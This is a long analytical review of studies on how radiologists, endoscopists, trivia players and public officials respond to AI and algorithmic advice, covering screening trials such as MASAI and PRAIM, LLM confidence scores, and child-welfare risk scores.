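Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should diagnose each patient, given how the radiologists actually behaved. For most patients, the best choice was either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, a radiologist using AI would have been the best choice for many more patients.

Two members of the team then tested a division of labour directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, with probabilities from the language model GPT-4o. The researchers first measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence, then used the results to predict accuracy under five policies. In a second experiment, accuracy under every policy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

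When the AI was confident, people who saw its probability did worse than if they had just followed it. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and give people the rest, along with its probability. Hiding the probability in the remaining cases worked about as well, though, because an uncertain AI added little to what people could work out alone. If people had to decide every case, showing them the probability improved their accuracy.

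They also tested a "stoplight" policy with only three levels, and it did about as well as the full range of probabilities. To keep wording from affecting the results, the screen showed each level as a probability, so the experiment shows only that people lost little from coarser information. People could react differently to coloured lights.

The participants gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They responded to the AI's information about right. The radiology study instead suggests that radiologists undervalued the AI. This difference matters for design because a clearer display of the AI's confidence would not correct people's overconfidence in themselves, though feedback on their own past decisions might.

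The best division of labour also changes as AI improves. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o, the best policy would still give some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

These policies aim to maximise correct answers and treat all types of error alike. In screening, most of the women whose mammograms an AI classifies with confidence are healthy, but a few have cancers it has missed. A programme that uses risk scores to decide which mammograms get less human attention needs to know how many cancers are in the low-scoring group, as well as the AI's overall accuracy.

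### Stated confidence from language models

An LLM can give a confidence score with its answer, but that score may not be calibrated. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) organised a trivia tournament in which one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

The tournament paired 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI systems. In one part, each human team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A team that always chose a correct AI answer when there was one would have scored 77.6%.

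Confidence scores contributed little to this success. They were a poor predictor of whether a team switched answers, and teams cited them as the reason for only 2.2% of revisions. Decisions based on the scores were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for decisions based on the players' own knowledge. The 52.3% figure is imprecise because it rests on few decisions, and teams may have turned to the scores only when they had nothing better. The scores were also not on the same scale, because different developers had built the 16 systems. On a question about the periodic table, a system with 93% confidence was wrong and another with 87% was right.

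Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, although these features did not predict whether the AI was right. The AI was more likely to be right when its explanation was coherent and showed an understanding of the question. Citing specific clues as evidence was the only feature that predicted both the players' choices and whether the AI was right. Explanations that cited clues made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

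AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 chest imaging study by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues in which confidence was more informative. Ten readers judged 100 cases with help from an LLM. The strong assistant, GPT-5, worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. The weak one, GPT-4o, worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. The gap does not show how much the descriptions helped, because the two assistants also used different models.

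Readers used the advice better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). For someone who would otherwise use the advice well half the time, these ratios correspond to about 79% and 67%. The model's confidence mattered less to experts, who presumably could rely more on their own knowledge.

Higher-quality rationales from the LLM made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). For one patient with a mass in the chest wall, the LLM suggested the wrong tumour and gave a rationale that scored four out of five for quality. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). If a reader would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions, a better rationale would raise this to about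 63% and greater expertise would lower it to about 35%.

The trivia and chest studies do not necessarily conflict, because Song's team measured whether readers made good use of the advice, while Gor's measured whether confidence led players to switch. Confidence scores are also easier to use when they come from one model at a time, but they help only if they vary with the AI's accuracy. Citizens often see a fixed warning beneath a chatbot that its answers may contain errors, but this warning is the same for right and wrong answers.

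### Wrong percentages and trained readers

A precise percentage can mislead as easily as a persuasive paragraph. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 fictional breast-imaging patients. Each included an AI estimate of cancer risk, given as a percentage with a short interpretation. For each patient, half the residents saw an estimate that matched expert opinion, and the other half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and a plan, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

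| Correct plans | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For patients with cancer, early-stage residents chose the correct plan 92% of the time when the AI's estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong. As in the Dratsch experiment, nobody worked without AI, so part of the gap may exist because the right estimates helped. The early-stage residents did not fully trust the wrong percentages. Their median confidence in them was three out of five, compared with one for the advanced residents.

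The paper also argues that AI estimates affect treatment plans more than they affect categories. Of the cases where the AI's estimate was wrong but residents chose the correct category, 19.4% still had a plan that followed the AI. The paper reports a rate of only 4.3% for the opposite mismatch, a wrong category with a correct plan.

The paper's totals contradict the second figure. When the estimates were wrong, residents chose the correct category in 93 of 150 cases and the correct plan in 101. If 18 of the 93 (19.4%) had a wrong plan, at most 75 cases had both right. So at least 26 cases (17% of the 150) had a correct plan but a wrong category. This mismatch was at least as common as the opposite one, which the paper emphasises. Residents also answered each case only once, so the study cannot show that anyone changed a plan because of the AI.

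The results suggest that advanced residents resisted the wrong estimates because they knew more about breast imaging. Knowing more about AI may not protect people in the same way. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. To find out whether the training made them less vulnerable, researchers would have to give the same advice to physicians without it. Sánchez treats the evidence that reliance on AI harms performance as preliminary, because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

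### When sources agree

Another way to show uncertainty is to split the advice by data source and let people see whether the parts agree. In a used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that this made people less likely to catch the AI's errors, although they had expected it to help. Participants overrode wrong advice in 41.9% of cases when they saw only the overall verdict, and in 35.8% when they also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications.

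The change came entirely from cars on which the two verdicts agreed.

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Both verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants who took the second verdict as confirmation may have been counting the same evidence twice, much as the radiologists did.

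Agreement also influenced the trivia players, and in their case it was often a good guide. They switched to a correct answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one was right. But when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. That would remove the false reassurance, but participants in this experiment did not use visible conflict, and had no reason to because it did not predict errors. In a system where conflict does predict errors, the screen could show how often the AI has been wrong in past cases with the same conflict.

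## Do the laboratory findings hold in working clinics?

In Taib's experiment, experienced NHS readers using AI found about half as many of the cancers it had missed as they found when reading alone. If the same happened in a screening programme and nothing offset it, more women with cancer would receive a clear result. But in two large studies of routine screening, one in Sweden and one in Germany, radiologists working with AI found more cancers overall than those working without it.

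### How the Swedish trial used its AI

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure. After each scan, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read, so the same 16 people worked in both. In the AI group, each examination went through these steps:

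1. A commercial program, Transpara, scored the images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region.
3. The radiologist saw the score in the worklist and next to the images, and first read the images without any marks.
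4. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist then looked again with marks on the suspicious areas. Lower-scoring examinations had no marks.
5. An extra flag identified roughly the riskiest 1%. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

The radiologist saw no marks on the first look but already knew the AI score, so that look was not free of AI influence. Lång and colleagues intended this. They expected that radiologists who knew how common cancer was at each score would be less willing to recall low-risk women and more willing to recall high-risk ones. The readers at Karolinska shifted their threshold in a similar way, though nobody had planned it.

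The table shows the first 39,996 women in the AI group, except for 306 whom the software could not score.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Marks | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | None | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | After a first look | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | After a first look | 208 |

Radiologists overrode the AI's extra flag for 301 of the 490 women who had one. They recalled the other 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

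### What happened to the women in MASAI

Sánchez gives the results for all 105,934 women. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. They include cancers that radiologists missed and cancers that were not yet visible.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
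| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44.2% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues counted readings but did not time them, so the reduction in hours could be larger or smaller than 44.2%.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also notes. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

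The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers do not fall. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them is overdiagnosis and leads to needless treatment.

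In the trial's interim analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not grown into surrounding tissue and might never do so. In the full trial, most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The European panel sees this as a sign of real benefit, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, point out that finding more cancers does not always lead to fewer recurrences or deaths. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain adds that the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness or collect data on ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the AI works equally well for different populations.

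MASAI also could not directly test whether radiologists overlook the cancers that the AI misses. Nobody ran the AI on the standard group's images, so the trial cannot compare how often radiologists found low-scoring cancers with and without the AI. Interval cancers provide an indirect check. If one radiologist who saw a low AI score had missed many more cancers than two radiologists who saw no score, the AI group should have had more interval cancers, unless the AI's help in finding other cancers made up for the difference.

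The trial compared two complete workflows that differed in the number of readers, the scores and the marks, so its results don't show how much each difference contributed.

### Tags and alerts in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently. For each examination, they could choose between their ordinary viewing software and a viewer with AI from Vara, a Berlin company some of whose staff co-wrote the paper.

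In the worklist, the AI viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal", which covered 57% of the women. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until the radiologist had finished reading. If the radiologist called the examination unsuspicious, an alert then marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. This is a form of answering first, but because the alert appears only after an unsuspicious reading, it can lead a radiologist to add a finding and never to drop one.

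Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. These radiologists changed their minds far more readily than the veterinary radiologists who answered first, perhaps because alerts appeared in fewer than one in 100 examinations.

Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. They do not yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for real cancers. Finding out will take two to three years of follow-up, which should also show how many interval cancers occurred.

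After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The adjustment matters because the women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the design of the software skewed them. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, which had a separate tab for them, and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. The AI viewer initially lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once, and its annotations did not display well in other software, which was inconvenient when colleagues met to discuss a suspicious case. As a result, women with cancer were more likely to end up in the group without AI.

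The raw figures were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists had read the images and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. Several other methods gave similar results, but the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on an adjustment of this kind.

### Did the "normal" tag make radiologists careless?

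The AI also classified the images that radiologists read in their ordinary software, but the software did not show them the results. This allows a rough comparison that MASAI cannot provide. The table covers only examinations that the AI classified as normal, and its rates come from the study's raw counts.

| Per 10,000 examinations classified as normal | AI viewer used | AI viewer not used |
|---|---|---|
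| Discussed at a consensus conference | 519 | 509 |
| Recalled | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsied | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancer found | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists who used the AI viewer recalled slightly more of the women it had tagged as normal than radiologists who didn't use it. These counts don't support Eisemann and colleagues' suggestion that the tag may use automation bias to good effect by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women.

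They nevertheless found only a little over half as many cancers among these women. The tag may have led them to overlook some, as the missing marks seemed to do in the NHS experiment. But the comparison rests on 45 cancers, 20 with the AI viewer and 25 without, so a gap of this size could be due to chance. Radiologists' habit of switching software could also explain it. If a radiologist opened a tagged examination, saw something suspicious and moved to the ordinary viewer to report it, any cancer would count as found without AI.

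Reading times are equally hard to interpret. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have looked less carefully because of the tag, but clearly normal images also take less time to read. Reading times from the ordinary software would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers could not measure them.

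Any effect the tag had on radiologists' attention could have changed the detection of only a few cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with the 17.6% they observed.

### Better on average, worse for some

AI can raise the total number of cancers found even when readers miss more of the cancers it fails to mark, but some groups of women may not benefit. In an invented example, 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and the AI marks 850 of the tumours. Without AI, readers find 80% of the tumours the AI would mark and 60% of those it would miss. With AI, they find 90% and 40%, respectively. Of the 1,000 women, 100 have a rare type of tumour that the AI is bad at recognising.

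| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common type, marked by the AI | 810 | 648 | 729 |
| Common type, missed by the AI | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| Rare type, marked by the AI | 40 | 32 | 36 |
| Rare type, missed by the AI | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 770 | 825 |

Readers find 85 more of the cancers that the AI marks and 30 fewer of those it misses, a net gain of 55. A trial would correctly show that AI improved detection overall, but among women with the rare type, readers find 60 cancers instead of 68. At these rates, AI helps a group only if it marks more than two-thirds of that group's cancers.

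The losses are also hard to notice. When a reader misses a tumour because the AI did not mark it, the case looks like any other missed cancer, and nobody can tell that the reader would have found it without the AI.

PRAIM gives mixed evidence on whether AI lowers detection for any group in practice. Detection was 12% to 23% higher with AI in every group that Eisemann and colleagues defined by age, breast density or previous screening. Results varied by tumour grade, which describes how abnormal the cancer cells look. Radiologists using AI found 30% more invasive cancers of the lowest grade but 29% fewer of the highest grade, which tend to grow fastest. The confidence interval for the 29% decrease is wide, from 1% to 48%. With so many categories, one such difference could arise by chance.

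In MASAI, by contrast, the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes than the standard group (43 versus 59). Fast-growing cancers that radiologists miss should often appear before the next screening, so these counts, though too small to prove a benefit, make it less likely that radiologists using AI missed many more aggressive cancers.

The AI is weakest on the cancers that radiologists also tend to miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version improved the rate for cancers found at screening (93.5%) but not for interval cancers (44.5%). Under the MASAI rules, a mammogram that scores below 10 is read by one radiologist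 instead of two. However, many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram, so neither the AI nor a second radiologist could have found them.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's output during their first reading, so it could not influence that reading. A high AI score could send a woman's images to a consensus conference even if the radiologists had not selected them. Eisemann and colleagues report that the AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and led to 4% fewer recalls.

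### After months of use

MASAI and PRAIM recorded how radiologists worked with AI when it was still fairly new to them. Lång and colleagues warn that once AI has a reputation for safety, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. Using AI for a long time could also affect how well people work without it.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which Repici and colleagues found that software flagging possible adenomas during the examination raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain came mainly from finding more adenomas smaller than 10 mm. The trial did not measure whether fewer patients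 later developed cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced such software with the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after adjustment for other factors.

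That does not prove that the doctors lost skill. The study had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI, so detection might have fallen anyway. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or the time of year may have mattered. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully, perhaps because they had grown used to the software's prompts. They might then recover quickly if they worked without it, but three months is too short to tell. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that tested the question directly, though he selected studies himself and did not aim for a complete list.

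Suppose that AI raises the detection rate by 14.4 points when it is on, as in the randomised trial, and that regular use lowers the rate by six points when it is off, as the Polish finding suggests. A department that used AI in at least 30% of examinations would then find adenomas in more patients overall, but the patients it examined without AI would be worse off than before AI was introduced. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different hospitals.

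Breast screening shows no similar decline so far. The same radiologists read for both groups in MASAI, so a loss of unassisted skill would have lowered detection in the standard group and made the AI look better than it was. But the standard group's detection rate of 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women matched the programme's usual rate of about five. However, because of random assignment, these radiologists still read without AI in about half of their sessions, which may have kept them in practice.

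## Do officials follow an algorithm's advice?

Officials often never learn whether it was a mistake to leave a family uninvestigated or dismiss an employee, whereas a radiologist who misses a cancer may find out within a year or two. Researchers who study officials therefore can't always measure accuracy. Many instead measure how often people follow an algorithm's advice, and whether they would follow a human expert's advice just as readily.

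### A score from an algorithm or from experts

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) used three survey experiments in the Netherlands to compare how people respond to advice from an algorithm and from human consultants. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. About half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Everyone read that the predictions were 95% accurate.

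The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants who let that teacher go were giving the score more weight than the evaluation.

| | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, citizens | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2, citizens | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3, civil servants | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

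The citizens, who can sit on such boards in the Netherlands, treated advice from the algorithm and the experts alike. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts. Most people in every group ignored the score and let the teacher with the worst evaluation go.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc write that they "did not find evidence" of automation bias, which does not rule it out. The combined results of the two citizen studies are compatible with people following the algorithm from about two percentage points less often than they followed the experts to four points more often.

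The claim also depends on Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's definition of automation bias as following an algorithm more than one would follow a human. The aviation and prescribing experiments instead compared people who had automated help with people who had none. Someone who blindly accepted every score, whether it came from an algorithm or a human, would show automation bias in the usual sense but not in theirs.

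Few participants accepted the score blindly, but checking it took almost no effort because the contradictory evaluation was next to it in a small table. Lyell's medical students, by contrast, had to open a drug reference to check an alert. The Dutch experiments show that people will give more weight to a written assessment than to a number when they see both, but not whether officials would go and look for the assessment.

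The task also had no right answer. If the scores really were 95% accurate, the people who ignored them may have relied too little on good advice.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People might also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. They tested this in study 2 by giving the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. They analysed the answers of the 792 participants of Dutch descent.

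| Let the lowest-scoring teacher go | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, score from algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, score from experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 2, both | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 3, both | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. The evidence is fairly weak. The difference is significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.04) but not in a two-sided test (p = 0.08). Nearly all of it came from participants who thought that experts had produced the score. Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, the gap was one percentage point. Because the two gaps do not differ significantly, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice, although the algorithm results alone provide little evidence of it.

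The design also cannot separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination. The teacher with the Moroccan name always had the lowest score. Suppose that, without scores, participants would let go a teacher with a Dutch name 5% of the time and one with a Moroccan name 9% of the time, and that a low score adds three percentage points in both cases. The results would be 8% and 12%, close to what the study found, even though the score had influenced both decisions equally. A group that saw no scores would have shown how much of the gap existed without them.

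Study 3 repeated the test with civil servants just after a scandal over childcare benefits. The Dutch tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to select benefit applications for extra checks, and one of its criteria was nationality. Officials who manually reviewed the selected applications wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey for Study 3 began on 2 February.

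The civil servants were less likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name, the opposite of what the citizens had done. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that could be due to chance.

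But the civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly as the survey panel had links to the government. Under either explanation, we learn little about how officials behave when there is no scandal. The scandal also showed that officials can review an algorithm's selections by hand and still harm the people it has wrongly selected.

### A warning that the AI discriminates

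The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people resist an AI's advice when they know it is discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a lending game. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

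A third of the participants chose without AI, a third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. Those with an AI read which one they had and what it favoured. Those with the generic AI also read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI no less than the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as "algorithm aversion" rather than automation bias.

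Although the AI's influence was weak, it changed who got the job or the loan. Participants without AI slightly favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the existing bias over nationality.

Unlike the Dutch study, this one had a group without AI, so it could test whether AI advice strengthens people's prejudices. Participants' preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices by about the same amount with and without AI. This suggests that the advice influenced choices alongside existing prejudices but did not strengthen them. Gaudeul and colleagues also report that people followed the generic AI more often when it favored the same groups they did, but that would happen even if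 the advice influenced everyone equally, because those people were already inclined to make the same choice.

The Commission published the findings as a lesson for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some AI systems. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) states that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is reasonable for overseers like those studied, who had a warning but no training, colleagues to consult or feedback on their decisions.

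The experiment gives only indirect evidence about public officials. Its participants worked in the private sector and had a financial reason to pick the applicant who would perform best, even if a discriminatory AI had identified that person. Officials are not usually paid according to how a claimant turns out, and may have to justify a refusal. But like the participants, they answer to an organisation. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people described their role as representing their employer, showed no wish to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The results make it doubtful that a warning about bias alone would make officials discount an AI's advice, but they can't be used to predict how often officials would follow it.

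### Risk scores in child protection meetings

Child protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. Some use an algorithm to score each report, usually by predicting whether the child will end up in foster care.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed how staff in Douglas County, Colorado, talked about such scores. They transcribed 41 meetings in which teams decided whether to investigate each of 207 reports. The teams saw scores for only some of the reports, which the county had selected at random. Scores ran from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care within two years, compared with 35% for those who scored 20.

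As the county had instructed, its teams read the family's history, then the new report, discussed both and reached an initial decision before they opened the score. A report took 12 minutes on average, but some took one minute and others 40.

The team's response depended on whether the score agreed with its view. If it did, the team noted this and moved on. One worker explained, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." The researchers saw no one question a score that matched the team's view.

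Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores "useless". The screen displayed the chance of foster care for each score, but the teams discussed only the score. No team agreed on a percentage above which it would investigate, though with such a threshold even a middling score would have favoured one decision over the other.

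When an extreme score contradicted the team, the workers usually explained it away. They gave three kinds of reasons:

- The algorithm gave too much weight to the past. It did not take in the new report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a low score.
- It overreacted to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking.
- It lacked context, such as whether a social worker was already visiting the family or whether the person making the report was in the middle of a divorce.

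Some of these objections were sound, because the algorithm did not use the new report. Others were based on guesses about how it worked. Several workers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the algorithm did not use criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. An official who misunderstands what a score includes may correct for a flaw it doesn't have, or count the same fact twice.

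Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision, both times towards investigating. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After they saw a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, which concerned sexual abuse, the team had left the matter to colleagues who already had an open report on the child. A score of 20 prompted the team to contact those colleagues and propose a joint investigation.

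The researchers also found no statistical link between the scores and the decisions, and take this as confirmation that the scores rarely mattered. But the estimate is so imprecise that a ten-point higher score could have cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or nearly doubled them. Finding a link would also have been weak evidence that the scores influenced decisions, since a team that never opened the score might still investigate high-scoring families more often because it had read the same histories the score was based on.

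The workers did not seem to resent the algorithm or see it as a threat to their authority. They used it as the protocol required and mostly kept their earlier decisions, much as the veterinary radiologists did when they answered first. The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew researchers would watch them.

### When the score on the screen was wrong

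Testing whether workers can tell good scores from bad ones requires cases where the score is known to be wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers thousands of reports to search for such cases.

The county introduced a score from 1 to 20 in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. If the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some of the data had reached the algorithm incorrectly, often as zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff had seen with recalculated ones and found that most were the same or close.

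Staff used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of families who would have qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58%.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. They therefore had some ability to tell correct labels from incorrect ones, but they still investigated more than half of the mislabelled families. Some of these investigations may have been justified for other reasons, such as what the caller had said.

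Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label about as often when the score on the screen was far too low as when it was right.

The mammogram readers, by contrast, missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. The type of error may explain the difference. The fault had removed facts from the calculation, such as a family's earlier contact with the agency, but staff could still read them in the county's records. An unmarked tumour is also still on the image, but recognising it takes skill and a careful search.

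Hindsight may explain part of the apparent skill. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores later, from records that had sometimes changed, for example when the agency named a different adult as the suspected abuser. If investigations added information that raised the recalculated scores, the original scores of investigated families would more often look too low. The researchers think these changes mattered less than the fault.

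The tool seems to have raised the share of high-risk families that staff investigated, yet staff investigated these families just as often when the fault kept their risk level off the screen. The tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in every case, or the families affected by the fault may have differed from the rest. A study of past decisions can't show which explanation is right.

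De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught some of the errors because they still had access to the original records and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The screen gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the missing data, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records.

### Better outcomes without following the score

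*Better Together?*, a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills (2025), used hospital records to measure whether children were safer, which neither of the studies above could show. It covered 4,681 cases in which teams of about five workers decided whether to investigate a reported family. For a random selection of families, the team could choose whether to consult a score like the one in Douglas County. Teams did so in at least 73% of decisions.

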